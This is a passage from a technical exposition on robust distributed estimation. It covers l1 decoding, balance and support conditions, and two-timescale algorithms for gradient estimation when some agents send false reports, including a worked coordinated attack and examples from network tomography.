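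The balance condition implies the support condition, because if some Az had at most 2q non-zero entries, the q largest would make up at least half of the total. When A is a column of n ones, all the entries of Az are equal, so both conditions reduce to q < n/2. Five agents who measure the same number can therefore tolerate two false reports under either decoder.

For the four-agent matrix, write z = (a, b), so Az = (2a, 2b, a + 2b, b − 2a). It is enough to check the inequality in the four directions z where some entry of Az is zero. Between two neighbouring directions of this kind, no entry changes sign, so both sides of the inequality change linearly for any fixed K. If the inequality holds at both ends, it holds in between.

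| Direction z | Sizes of the entries of Az | Largest | Sum of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (2, −1) | 4, 2, 0, 5 | 5 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | 2, 4, 5, 0 | 5 | 6 |

The largest entry is always smaller than the sum of the others, so the matrix satisfies the balance condition for q = 1. No matrix with four rows and two columns can satisfy it for a larger q, since (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

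The two conditions differ for A = (10, 1, 1)ᵀ, where agent 1 observes 10v and the other two agents observe v. If the true v is 0 and agent 1 reports 10, the reports are (10, 0, 0). Fewest-liars decoding correctly returns 0, because the candidate 0 makes only one report false while the candidate 1 makes two false. ℓ1 decoding returns 1, because the total absolute mismatch is 2 for the candidate 1 and 10 for the candidate 0.

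The matrix passes the support condition for q = 1, because every non-zero z gives three non-zero entries. It fails the balance condition, because 10 is not less than 1 + 1, so the easier computation gives less protection. The group can still detect the failure here, because the answer 1 leaves two mismatches when at most one report can be false, and therefore fails the test from the previous subsection.

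Rescaling fixes this example. Dividing agent 1's row and report by 10 turns the matrix into three ones and the reports into (1, 0, 0), whose median is 0. Such rescaling doesn't affect the support condition, but it can change the balance condition. It can also reduce accuracy when readings are noisy. If all three sensors have the same noise, agent 1's reading determines v ten times more precisely than the others do, but the rescaled decoder no longer gives it extra weight.

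Candès and Tao also tested ℓ1 decoding on larger random matrices with random errors. It recovered v exactly as long as fewer than about 17% of the reports were false when n = 2d, and about 34% when n = 4d. The support condition would allow 25% and 37.5%, so ℓ1 decoding loses less when there are more readings. Their proven guarantee for large random matrices is much weaker. It covers 0.023% of the reports when n = 2d, or two errors in 10,000 reports, and they call their own bounds overly pessimistic. The experiments don't replace a guarantee, because faulty agents can choose the worst errors for a given matrix instead of random ones.

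### Checking a matrix in advance

The method in the table works for any A, but it quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. With d unknowns, one has to check every direction that makes d − 1 independent rows zero. For 100 agents and 10 unknowns, there can be 1.9 trillion such directions.

No polynomial-time test works for every matrix unless P = NP. Halder and colleagues point out that deciding whether Az has at most 2q non-zero entries for some non-zero z is NP-complete. In *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove a corresponding result for the balance condition, stated for the compressive sensing problem.

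The two problems are linked by a matrix F for which Fx = 0 exactly when x has the form Az. Multiplying the reports by F removes v and leaves Fy = Fe, so the task becomes finding the sparse list e from the known list Fe. When A is a column of ones, F can take the differences between successive reports, which are all zero when every agent is honest. The balance condition on A becomes the null space property of F, which textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) use to explain when minimising a sum of absolute values recovers a sparse list. Tillmann and Pfetsch show that it is NP-hard to compute the largest share of the total that q entries can have, which is the number to compare with one half.

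Candès and Tao instead use the restricted isometry property, which requires F to roughly preserve the Euclidean length of every sparse list. This property is sufficient but not necessary for ℓ1 decoding, and Tillmann and Pfetsch show that certifying it is also NP-hard.

A test that takes less computation is often good enough. For each agent i, it uses one linear program to find the largest share of Σ |(Az)ⱼ| that agent i's entry can contribute in any direction z. If the largest of these shares is s and qs < 1/2, no q agents can reach half of the total, so the balance condition holds. For five ones, s is 1/5, which correctly allows q = 2. It is 5/11 for the four-agent matrix and 5/6 for (10, 1, 1)ᵀ. The test is exact for q = 1. For larger q, it can reject a matrix that satisfies the balance condition, because different agents may reach their largest shares in different directions.

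### Several readings from one agent

An agent may supply several readings, for instance by measuring different combinations of the unknowns at different times. If the agent is faulty, all of its readings may be false, so what matters is how many agents are faulty. Both conditions have versions that count agents instead of readings.

The support condition now requires every non-zero z to affect at least one reading from each of more than 2q agents, and the proof is the same as before. For decoding, Fawzi and colleagues combine each agent's mismatches into one number, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, and then minimise the sum of these numbers over the agents. This treats an agent with ten false readings as one large error. The balance condition is the same except that each agent's combined entries of Az replace the single |(Az)ᵢ|, and it is again necessary and sufficient.

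Several different readings per agent can remove the penalty for having many unknowns. Fawzi and colleagues give an example in which n quantities sit in a ring, with one sensor at each position, and every quantity moves to the next position at each time step. With n = 5, each quantity has been measured by only one sensor after one step, so the group cannot correct any error. After three steps, each has been measured by three sensors, enough for fewest-liars decoding to handle one faulty sensor. After five steps, every sensor has measured every quantity, and the grouped ℓ1 decoder can handle two faulty sensors, the most that any method can with five.

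This works only if the same sensors stay faulty throughout and the new readings involve new combinations of the unknowns. Measuring the same slope again at the same x does not add a new combination, because it repeats a row of A.

Fawzi and colleagues also simulated a standard test model of a power grid, with 35 sensors and 10 unknowns. Over at most ten time steps, the decoder recovered the state in all 200 runs when up to four randomly chosen sensors were under attack, and in more than 90% of runs with up to twelve. They allowed attacks on every sensor except the one that measures a generator's rotor angle, because the other 34 cannot determine the state. By the support condition, correction of even one error is not guaranteed if that sensor can be attacked, so the number of sensors alone does not measure redundancy.

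### Small errors in every reading

Real readings, perturbation estimates included, are never exact. The model becomes

y = Av + e + w,

where w is a list of small errors that affects every report. Fewest-liars decoding in its simple form breaks down, because almost every report now has a mismatch and the count no longer separates true reports from false ones.

ℓ1 decoding degrades gradually. Repeating the sufficiency proof with w included shows that the distance between the estimate and the true v is at most

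(2/γ) × Σ |wᵢ| over the true reports,

where γ is the smallest difference between the two sides of the balance condition over all sets K and all z of length 1. For the four-agent matrix γ is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If three honest readings are each off by up to 0.01, the estimate is off by at most 0.13, no matter what the fourth agent reports. Roy and colleagues use the same margin, divided by n, in their convergence rates for an online version.

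Candès and Randall (2006), in *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, designed decoders specifically for this mixture of gross and small errors. Their idea is to let the decoder explain away a limited amount of noise before it adds up the mismatches. It chooses v and a noise list u that minimise

Σ |yᵢ − (Av)ᵢ − uᵢ|,

subject to a limit ε on the length of u. A further constraint, Aᵀu = 0, keeps u from containing anything that a change in v could explain. A second version limits each |uᵢ| separately, which makes the problem a linear program.

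They compare the result with an ideal that is unattainable in practice, the least-squares estimate from the same noisy readings without gross errors. For suitable random matrices, if the share of gross errors is below a threshold that depends on d/n, the error exceeds that of the ideal estimate by at most a constant times ε/√(1 − d/n). For the linear program, the bound also shrinks when there are fewer gross errors. In simulations with n = 2d and 15% gross errors, the mean squared error was usually less than three times the ideal. The gross errors in these simulations were sign changes at random positions, a milder attack than colluding agents could mount.

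A faulty agent can also hide a false value within the noise. Suppose three honest agents report 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3 for the same quantity and two faulty agents report 100. The median is 2.3. The faulty agents have moved the estimate to the edge of the honest range, but they cannot move it beyond that range. They can cause a larger error when the honest reports are more spread out.

If the same agents stay faulty, the remedy is to average each agent's readings over many rounds before decoding. Suppose the true slope is 3, and each of three honest agents independently reads 8 or −2 with equal probability, while two faulty agents always report 100. Decoding each round by taking the median of the five reports gives the largest honest reading, which is 8 in seven rounds out of eight on average. The decoded values therefore average about 6.75, and more rounds do not bring that average closer to 3.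 If the group averages each agent's readings first, the three honest averages approach 3, and so does the median of all five averages.

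## The broadcast algorithm in which every agent decodes for itself

Averaging an honest agent's readings before decoding helps only if those readings average to the true slope. With simultaneous perturbation, an active faulty agent can shift that average. Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's algorithm therefore keeps a separate average for every agent in every activation pattern and applies ℓ1 decoding to the full table. There is no server, so every honest agent keeps and decodes its own copy of the table.

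### One round, step by step

The algorithm estimates ∇F at one fixed point x. Write m(i,u) for the running average of agent i's readings in rounds with activation pattern u, and Aᵢ for row i of A. Each agent stores these averages and a current guess of v. Round k goes as follows:

1. A random process picks the activation pattern u.
2. Every active honest agent tosses a fair coin and shifts its input by +δ or −δ. Active faulty agents shift theirs as they like.
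3. Every active honest agent computes its reading zᵢ from the change in F and broadcasts it. Faulty agents can broadcast anything.
4. Every honest agent updates the averages of the active agents for this pattern, and leaves the rest of the table alone:

   m(i,u) ← m(i,u) + b(k) [zᵢ − m(i,u)].

5. Every honest agent updates v, using the whole table:

   v ← v + a(k) Σ Aᵢᵀ sign(m(i,u) − Aᵢv),

   where the sum runs over all entries and the sign is +1, 0 or −1.
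6. The gradient estimate is Av.

Honest agents that start with the same table and the same v hear the same broadcasts and do the same arithmetic, so they always agree on the gradient without further messages. They need to know which agents were active, or they would update the wrong entries.

The table has a separate entry for each pattern to limit which averages faulty agents can corrupt. Suppose that two of six agents are faulty and that all 63 possible patterns occur. An honest agent is active in 32 of them, and 24 of those include a faulty agent. A single average over all its rounds would mix true and false readings, so the faulty agents could corrupt every average in the group. With separate entries, the averages for the eight patterns without a faulty agent stay correct.

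This protection can require a large table and many rounds. The table can have up to n·2^(n−1) entries, which is 192 for six agents and about 10 million for 20. Each average improves slowly if its pattern is rare. In the capacity example, 10% accuracy with all six agents active requires 500 readings, which take about 31,500 rounds to collect if all 63 patterns are equally common.

Step 5 takes a small descent step on the sum of absolute mismatches, so the update depends only on the sign of each mismatch. *Online Learning with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Reiffers-Masson and Thoppe, 2023) points out that, in a similar algorithm, this limits a faulty agent's effect on each update to a change of sign.

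In the capacity example, A is a column of ones. Suppose all six slopes are 1, the agents move one at a time, the four honest averages have reached 1, and the two faulty agents keep theirs at −100. While v is between −100 and 1, four entries push it up and two push it down, so it rises by 2a(k) per round. Above 1, all six push it down, so it falls by 6a(k) per round. As a result, v ends up oscillating around 1 in steps that shrink as a(k) does.

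### Why there are two step sizes

The step sizes a(k) and b(k) both shrink to zero, but a(k) shrinks faster, so a(k)/b(k) also goes to zero. Each has an infinite sum, which lets the estimates recover from any starting point. The sums of their squares are finite, which makes the random errors die out. One valid choice is b(k) = k^(−0.6) and a(k) = k^(−0.9). After 1,000 rounds a(k) is about an eighth of b(k), and after a million rounds it is about a sixtieth.

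*Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) explains that one can analyse the fast quantities (here, the averages) as if the slow ones (here, v) were frozen, and the slow ones as if the fast ones had already settled. The result should be the same as averaging for a long time and then decoding once, except that the agents have an estimate to use in the meantime.

Reiffers-Masson and Amigo only sketch why the algorithm converges, using this theory. Borkar's version of the standard theorem requires update rules without jumps, estimates that stay bounded, and a unique resting point for each part. The sign in step 5 jumps, so the theorem does not apply directly. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the kind of randomness that picks the activation patterns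 and prove that the estimates stay bounded instead of assuming it, but they also rule out jumps. A faulty agent can also keep its averages from settling. Ganesh and colleagues solved the problems of jumps and unsettled averages for their own algorithm, in which a server queries one randomly chosen agent at a time and there is no function to probe.

### What the theorem guarantees

Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's theorem is about the decoding alone. It concerns the values that the averages approach after many rounds, in the limit of small δ. Put all the entries of the table into one long list y. A correct entry for agent i equals Aᵢv, so

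y = A₁v + e,

where A₁ repeats row i of A once for every pattern that includes agent i, and e holds the errors. This is the decoding problem of the previous section with a taller matrix. The theorem adapts Fawzi and colleagues' result: if A₁ meets the balance condition for the number of false entries, the decoder returns v exactly. The algorithm itself uses a fixed δ, which leaves a small bias in the correct averages and therefore in the estimate.

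The theorem overestimates the number of false entries. For every pattern with a faulty agent, it counts n false entries, including the blank entries for inactive agents. If six agents move one at a time, a single faulty agent therefore counts as six false entries. The table has only six non-blank entries, so the condition can never hold, even though five of the six readings are correct.

Counting only active agents fixes this. The proof of ℓ1 decoding compares the entries that may be false with all the others, so it is enough that for every nonzero z and every possible set of q faulty agents,

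Σ |Aᵢz| over entries whose pattern includes a faulty agent < Σ |Aᵢz| over the other entries.

When A is a column of ones, this means that the faulty agents must be able to spoil fewer than half of the entries.

### What it takes to know A

All of this relies on the assumption that ∇F(x) = A v(x), with A known to every agent. The assumption holds when F(x) = h(Bx), where B is a known matrix with d rows and n columns. F then depends on the n inputs only through d combinations of them. By the chain rule,

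∇F(x) = Bᵀ ∇h(Bx),

so A = Bᵀ and v(x) = ∇h(Bx). The function h can remain unknown. In the capacity example, B is a single row of ones, which adds up the load.

In a richer example, agent i sends xᵢ units of traffic along a known route through a network, and F is the total delay, which depends only on the load on each link. Each row of B stands for a link, with a 1 for every agent whose route uses it. The unknown vector v lists how fast the total delay grows with the load on each link, and an agent's slope is the sum of the entries of v along its route. Agents with overlapping routes can therefore check one another.

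Roy and colleagues use the same kind of matrix to infer the average delays of links from the delays of whole paths. Their example has seven paths and eight links, so even seven honest agents could not determine all the delays. They assume that five of the links have the same average delay, which leaves four unknowns. This assumption adds enough redundancy for the resulting matrix, with seven rows and four columns, to satisfy the balance condition for one faulty agent.

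Functions of the form h(Bx) are called ridge functions. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino, 2017) shows that they arise throughout physics. A physical law can't depend on the choice of units, so its output must be a ridge function of the logarithms of its inputs. With n inputs and r independent base units, n − r + 1 combinations of these logarithms are enough, and one can compute B from the units alone. For six inputs and three base units, such as metres, kilograms and seconds, d is 4, so the limit of (n − d)/2 allows at most one false report per set of six. The agents would also have to scale their inputs by a fixed percentage, so that the logarithms move by a fixed amount.

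The assumption requires F to be a ridge function, meaning that it has the form h(Aᵀx). If ∇F(x) = A v(x) everywhere, F has zero slope in every direction w for which Aᵀw = 0. Grey (2026), in *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces*, proves that, under mild conditions, a function whose slope is zero everywhere in some directions depends only on the remaining ones. Grey also reviews a way to find the important combinations of the coordinates of x, which is to average the matrix ∇F(x)∇F(x)ᵀ over many points x and take the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. But this method needs trustworthy gradients, so the group would have to apply it before any agent turned faulty.

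Every differentiable function satisfies the assumption with A equal to the identity matrix and v(x) = ∇F(x), but then d = n and the agents can't check one another. If a faulty agent broadcasts 50 in every round, the decoder returns 50 for that agent's slope. More activation patterns don't help, because they only add readings from the same agent.

Using the wrong A can do as much damage as a faulty agent. Suppose that agent 6's input counts double in the capacity example, so that the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, but the group still uses a column of ones as A. With single activation and no faults, the decoder returns the median, which is 1. It therefore assigns agent 6 half its true slope and treats that agent's correct reports as errors, and more rounds do not fix this. With the correct matrix, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2)ᵀ, all six reports fit.

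### The six-agent experiment

Reiffers-Masson and Amigo tested the algorithm on the capacity example with no faulty agents and with two. They ran each case with single activation and with simultaneous activation, where all possible groups of agents take turns to move, and plotted ten runs and their average. They report that the estimates approach the true gradient, and that the activation scheme and the faulty agents both affect the results. The paper gives the results only as curves, without error figures, and doesn't specify C, δ, the step sizes or what the faulty agents did.

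Reiffers-Masson and Amigo also don't check whether the experiment meets the theorem's condition. Since A is a column of ones, one can check it by counting. With single activation, the table has six entries and two faulty agents can corrupt only their own two, so the condition holds.

With simultaneous activation, the six agents form 63 nonempty groups. Each agent belongs to 32 of them, which makes 6 × 32 = 192 entries. If two agents are faulty, only 15 groups contain only honest agents. Each honest agent belongs to eight of those, so 4 × 8 = 32 entries are safe. The faulty agents can spoil the other 160, but the condition allows at most 95. Even one faulty agent can spoil 112, which also exceeds the limit.

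| Groups that take turns to move | Entries | Can be spoiled by one faulty agent | Can be spoiled by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| All pairs | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| All groups of three | 60 | 30 | 48 |
| All nonempty groups | 192 | 112 | 160 |

The condition requires less than half, so pairs are safe against one faulty agent, but groups of three are not. Adding honest agents does not rescue the scheme that uses all groups. The share of safe entries there is

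(1 − q/n) / 2^q,

which is below one half for every n as soon as one agent is faulty.

### Making the false readings agree

A faulty agent that knows the honest agents' coin tosses can make the errors in many spoiled entries all point the same way, which does more harm than errors pointing in different directions.

Suppose that the true slope is 1 for all six inputs, and a faulty agent wants the group to find −1. It tosses a coin of its own to get Δ = +1 or −1. Let S be the sum of all the draws in the active group, including this one. If every agent were honest and the slope really were −1, F would change by −δS. To produce that change, the faulty agent shifts its input by

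δ(Δ − 2S).

The other active agents' shifts add up to δ(S − Δ), so the total shift is −δS. Because the true slope is 1, F also changes by about −δS.

Suppose four honest agents draw +1, +1, +1 and −1, and the faulty agent draws +1. Then S is 3, the faulty agent shifts by −5δ, and F falls by about 3δ. The honest agents divide this change by their own shifts and get −3, −3, −3 and +3. The faulty agent broadcasts −3. Apart from small terms due to the curvature of F, an honest group with the same draws would get the same readings from a function with slope −1. The readings also match the change in F that everyone observes, so no check within the round can detect the fault.

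Over many rounds, every spoiled average approaches −1. If two faulty agents are active together, one can make the shift for both. With two faulty agents, the table ends up with 160 entries near −1 and 32 near 1, so ℓ1 decoding returns −1. Agents that used this estimate to reduce F would move in the wrong direction. One faulty agent is enough to cause this error, because 112 false entries outnumber 80 true ones.

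The group has enough information to prevent this. If it used only the six single-agent entries and ignored the other 186, it would have four values of 1 and two of −1, and the median would be correct. It could also search for a set of at most two agents whose removal leaves only patterns that agree with one another. In this attack, only the two faulty agents form such a set. With six agents there are 15 pairs to try, but the search quickly becomes impractical in larger groups. ℓ1 decoding fails because it weights every entry equally, even though one faulty agent can spoil many entries.

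A milder attack could explain why the published curves still approach the true gradient. If the faulty agents broadcast false values but choose their shifts without regard to the honest draws, the honest averages stay nearly correct. Only the faulty agents' own 64 entries, a third of the table, are false, so the median still gives the true slope. Without knowing which attack Reiffers-Masson and Amigo simulated, we cannot conclude from their curves that the algorithm withstands the worst case.

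*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) applies five attacks directly to perturbation estimates, including sign flipping and one tailored to the trimmed mean, a robust average. Roy and colleagues let one faulty agent out of seven see the gradient estimates derived from the other six agents' reports. That agent then reports a value that puts its own estimate as close as possible to the mean of the others' estimates plus one standard deviation.

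Reiffers-Masson and Amigo leave the choice of activation patterns to future work. For a column of ones, counting the safe entries gives some guidance. If all groups of s agents take turns and n is large, the share of safe entries is about (1 − q/n)^s. To keep this share above one half, the share of faulty agents must be below 50% with single activation, about 29% with pairs, 21% with groups of three, and 7% with groups of ten.

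## Convergence when faulty agents keep sending false values

When agents take turns, a faulty agent can corrupt only its own readings. Ganesh and colleagues proved convergence for a problem where this always holds, because there is no function to disturb. The unknown is μ, the average of a random list of d numbers. Agent i can sample one fixed linear combination of these numbers, whose average is Aᵢμ, where Aᵢ is row i of the known matrix A. An honest agent returns a fresh sample whenever a server queries it. A faulty agent can return any number, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The same agents stay faulty throughout.

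Fawzi and colleagues' decoder has to handle only one list of false reports. Here the server requests values repeatedly, and each request gives every faulty agent another chance to distort the estimate.

### One question at a time

The server stores a running average m(i) for each agent and a current guess v of μ. Round k goes as follows:

1. The server picks an agent i at random, with equal probabilities, and asks it for a sample.
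2. It moves its guess: v ← v + a(k) Aᵢᵀ sign(m(i) − Aᵢv).
3. It updates that agent's average: m(i) ← m(i) + b(k) [sample − m(i)].

These are the two updates of Reiffers-Masson and Amigo's algorithm, with one agent per round and one average per agent. As before, both step sizes shrink to zero and a(k) shrinks faster.

The server acts on each reply at once, so it never has a full set of simultaneous reports to compare. Ganesh and colleagues list four earlier methods for this situation. Two need trusted data on the server to check replies against, one discards many correct replies during an attack, and one makes the server wait until several groups of agents have replied. Their algorithm uses the matrix A and the stored averages in place of trusted data.

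The sign function limits how far a false reply can move v. Suppose five agents measure the same number and a faulty one reports a million. Its average becomes enormous, but when the server next picks that agent, v moves up by a(k), as far as it would for an average slightly above v. For a general matrix, v moves by a(k) times the length of Aᵢ, and the faulty agent can choose only whether it moves forwards or backwards along Aᵢ. The limit is explicit in a version in Thoppe's slides, where the server sends v to the agent, which keeps its own average and replies with just the sign.

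### Five agents and one number

Let A be a column of five ones, so that all the agents measure the same number μ, and suppose the honest averages have settled at μ. If two agents are faulty and v is below μ, the three honest agents push v up whenever the server picks them, and the faulty agents can at worst push it down whenever they are picked. Even then, v rises on average by (3 − 2)/5 = 1/5 of a step per round. With three faulty agents, v can instead move away from μ at the same average speed. In Ganesh and colleagues' simulation of this example, the estimate converges with two faulty agents and diverges with three.

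But convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose v starts 10 units below μ and both faulty agents always push it down. The steps must add up to 50 before v reaches μ. The convergence theorem allows both a(k) = k^(−0.9), which takes about 55 million rounds, and a(k) = k^(−0.7), which takes about 10,000. a(k) = 1/√k would take about 660 rounds, but the theorem doesn't cover those steps because they shrink too slowly.

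### A set of possible motions

The standard analysis of such an algorithm, which treats its average movement as a smooth motion described by a differential equation, does not work here because the equation gives only one velocity for each position. When v is below μ in the five-agent example, its velocity can be anything from 1/5 to 1, depending on what the two faulty agents do, and they can change their behaviour at any time. The honest agents' contribution to the velocity also jumps as v crosses μ.

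Ganesh and colleagues use a differential inclusion instead, which assigns a set of allowed velocities to each position. The velocity of v can be any

(1/n) Σ λᵢ Aᵢᵀ,

where λᵢ is the correct sign for each honest agent and any number from −1 to 1 for each faulty agent. If v already matches an honest agent's average exactly, that agent's λᵢ can also be anything from −1 to 1, which takes care of the jump. Many different paths can start from the same point, and the proof has to show that all of them lead to μ.

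It does so by following the squared distance from v to μ. Write z = v − μ. An honest agent's push always reduces the mismatch Aᵢz, so half the squared distance changes at the rate

(1/n) [ −Σ |Aᵢz| over the honest agents + Σ λᵢAᵢz over the faulty agents ].

The faulty agents do the most damage when each λᵢ has the same sign as Aᵢz, which turns the second sum into Σ |Aᵢz|. Under the balance condition, this sum is smaller than the honest sum for every non-zero z. The distance therefore shrinks whatever the faulty agents do, even if they change tactics or coordinate. The total absolute mismatch would be a more obvious quantity to track, since the honest updates are designed to reduce it, but Ganesh and colleagues could not prove that it always falls.

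The actual algorithm differs from this idealised motion because the honest averages are never exactly right. A small error in m(i) can flip a sign. This happens only when v is already so close to fitting agent i that |Aᵢz| is no larger than the error in m(i), so a wrong sign does little harm. Summed over the honest agents, the harm to the rate above is at most

(2/n) Σ |m(i) − Aᵢμ|,

which goes to zero as the averages settle. No other agent can interfere with those averages, because each uses only its own agent's samples.

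The remaining step is to show that v does not go to infinity before the averages settle. The proof stops the process at the first round in which the honest averages' error exceeds some fixed multiple of its expected size. Until then, the squared distance stays below a non-negative martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Non-negative martingales always converge to a finite limit. With probability 1, there is some multiple that the error never exceeds, so v stays bounded and converges to μ.

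Ganesh and colleagues also show that the balance condition is necessary, even when the samples contain no noise. The algorithm therefore tolerates exactly as many faulty agents as ℓ1 decoding does with a single list of exact reports.

### How quickly the error falls

The 2023 proof gives no convergence rate for v. Roy and colleagues prove one after making two changes. If a step takes v outside a bounded region known to contain μ, the server moves it to the nearest point in the region. The server also outputs a weighted average of v over the later rounds, such as the last half, to smooth out the back-and-forth movement caused by the signs.

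They measure the error by the average mismatch, f(v) = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ(v − μ)|, and prove that its expected value after k rounds is of order 1/√k. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. With a(k) = 1/√k and b(k) = 1/k, and an answer averaged over the last half of the rounds, the bound is about

(8KD² + 5.5L² + 11CΔ)/√k.

Here D is the greatest distance from the starting guess to any point in the region, L is the length of the longest row of A, and Δ measures the noise in the samples. K and C depend on the number of faulty agents and on how the agents report.

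Two other choices of step size require knowing the number of rounds in advance. One keeps *a* fixed while b(k) shrinks, and again gives a rate of 1/√k. The other keeps both fixed and gives √(ln k)/√k, where the extra factor √(ln k) is about 3.7 after a million rounds.

The order 1/√k is the best possible for a method that uses only noisy slopes on general convex functions with corners, like this sum of absolute values. This limit holds even if every agent is honest, so faulty agents affect only the constants.

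K is an upper limit on the factor by which they can weaken the pull towards μ. It is given by

K = 1 + 2qL/γ,

where γ is the margin of the balance condition, the same margin that limited the effect of small errors on one-time decoding. When n agents measure one number, this reduces to n/(n − 2q). With two faulty agents out of five, K is 5, which matches the earlier calculation that v moves at a fifth of its full speed.

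| Agents | Faulty | K |
|---|---|---|
| Five measuring one number | 0 | 1 |
| Five measuring one number | 1 | 5/3 |
| Five measuring one number | 2 | 5 |
| 101 measuring one number | 10 | 1.25 |
| 101 measuring one number | 50 | 101 |
| The four-agent matrix with two unknowns | 1 | 11 |

In a network of five agents, going from one faulty agent to two triples K, so the first term of the bound takes nine times as many rounds to reach the same size. K does not multiply the noise term, so in the bound, faulty agents mainly slow the correction of a bad starting guess.

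A small average mismatch f(v) also guarantees that v is close to μ, because the distance between them is at most n/γ times f(v). For the four-agent matrix, if the average mismatch is 0.01, that distance is at most 0.09.

### The cost of reporting singly

Roy and colleagues also analyse a synchronous version in which every agent reports in every round. The rate has the same order, but the constant C rises by a factor of √n, from 2(n − q)/n to 2(n − q)/√n, when agents report one at a time. Thoppe, Dhankshiru and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Resilient Distributed Estimation using Intermittent and Heterogeneous Data*, describe this loss as inevitable when data arrive sporadically. After k rounds, the server has received only about k/n reports from each agent, so each average is less accurate, and adding honest agents makes each agent report less often.

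The √n in the noise term cancels when the comparison uses the same total number of reports instead of rounds, because each synchronous round uses n reports.

Part of the noise in the single-report analysis comes from how the server updates its averages. The 2023 algorithm leaves the averages of agents that were not asked unchanged. In Roy and colleagues' version, the server treats those agents as if they had reported 0 and multiplies the chosen agent's report by n to compensate. Suppose five agents each measure exactly 2. The input to an agent's average is then 10 in a fifth of the rounds and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 2, the correct value, but its variance is 16 even though the measurements have no noise. This is why, when agents report singly, Δ depends on the size of the unknown averages as well as on the noise.

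SAGE, an earlier method from *Resilient Distributed Parameter Estimation with Heterogeneous Data* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2018), limits each measurement's influence differently and uses no server. Each agent averages its own measurements, exchanges estimates with its neighbours, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the mismatch with its averaged measurements, up to a cap that shrinks over time. The attacker is weaker than a faulty agent because it can falsify measurements but not the messages between agents. If enough measurements are sound, every agent's estimate converges to the true value.

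The proven rate for SAGE is slower than 1/√k. Its error is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as k^(−τ) only for τ below 1/4, so reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes more than 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for 1/√k. Measurement noise alone would rule out any rate faster than 1/√k. SAGE also has a stricter condition on the measurements, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ AᵢᵀAᵢ, summed over the sound measurements with rows scaled to length 1, to exceed a measure of the possible disturbance. For the four-agent matrix with one false measurement, both numbers are 1, so this condition just fails, although the balance condition holds. SAGE may still converge in such cases, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

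### A comparison with seven agents

Roy and colleagues compared their algorithm with existing methods on a problem with seven agents, one of them faulty, and four unknown averages between 5 and 14. The noise on each quantity had a standard deviation of 100, so even an average of 10,000 samples was typically off by 1. The faulty agent used the attack described in the previous section.

The competing methods turn each agent's average into a gradient of a squared error and combine the seven gradients with a robust rule. The rules are Krum, which selects one agent's gradient, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, an approximate geometric median, and a filtering method called RAGE. Some versions first average the gradients within groups of up to three. These groups are random "buckets" when all agents report together and mostly fixed "buffers" when agents report one at a time. With buffers,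 the server waits until every group has at least one report.

Roy and colleagues ran each setting ten times. They report that their algorithm is competitive when agents report together and substantially better when agents report one at a time. Its advantage is largest when they multiply A by ten to make the agents' gradients differ more. They present the results as curves, without error figures.

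The advantage is plausible because rows of A that point in different directions give honest agents different gradients, which are hard to tell apart from false ones under robust rules. But the experiment is weak evidence of how large the advantage is. It uses one matrix, the same faulty agent every time, and one attack. That attack was adapted from work on robust averages and is not the worst case for sign updates, since a faulty agent that knew μ could push v away from μ whenever asked.

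The tenfold scaling is also hard to interpret. It makes the gradients of the squared error 100 times larger but the sign updates only ten times larger, while the step sizes stay the same. Some of the competing methods' extra error may therefore come from steps that are too long. Roy and colleagues tried two step-size schedules for these methods on the original matrix but did not tune the schedules for the scaled matrix.

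### Finding slow links in a network

The matrix in that experiment comes from network tomography, the problem of inferring link delays from path delays. Administrators often cannot measure a link's delay directly. The average path delays equal P times the average link delays, where the matrix P has a 1 wherever a path uses a link. Each path has a monitor that reports its delay. According to Thoppe, some monitors might report false delays to disrupt a service, hide illegal activity, mislead traffic management or sabotage a competitor.

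P rarely has enough redundancy by itself, so Roy and colleagues assume that some links have the same average delay. In general, if the link delays have the form Bθ for a known matrix B and a shorter list θ, then the path delays are PBθ. The decoder can use A = PB and look for θ, which has fewer unknowns.

A smaller network shows how this works. Three computers connect to one hub and a fourth connects to another hub, with a backbone link between the hubs. There are five links and six paths between computers. The fourth computer's link and the backbone always appear together, so even honest monitors cannot separate their delays. Now suppose that all four computers' links have the same average delay s, and call the backbone's delay b. Three paths then take 2s and the other three take 2s + b, so

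A = three rows (2, 0) and three rows (2, 1).

This matrix meets the balance condition for one faulty monitor. If s is 3 milliseconds and b is 10, the paths take 6 or 16 milliseconds, and at least two honest monitors support each true value.

The result depends on this assumption, and an error in it may not be detectable from the reports. If the fourth computer's link really takes 5 milliseconds, the three longer paths take 18 milliseconds. All six reports still fit the model perfectly, with s = 3 and b = 12, so the decoder adds the extra 2 milliseconds to the backbone.

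### Recovering part of the unknowns

Sometimes no reasonable assumption adds enough redundancy, and faulty agents can prevent recovery of the full μ. Some of its entries, or combinations of them, may still be recoverable. In the earlier example where three agents measure v₁ and two measure v₂, one faulty agent can prevent recovery of v₂ but not v₁.

Halder and colleagues prove that a linear combination of the unknowns can always be recovered despite q false reports if and only if every group of n − 2q agents could determine it from true readings. In the five-agent example, n − 2q is 3. Any three agents include one that measures v₁, so v₁ can be recovered, but v₂ cannot, because agents 1, 2 and 3 together have no information about it. Halder and colleagues also prove that any quantity a method can always recover, linear or not, is a function of the recoverable linear combinations.

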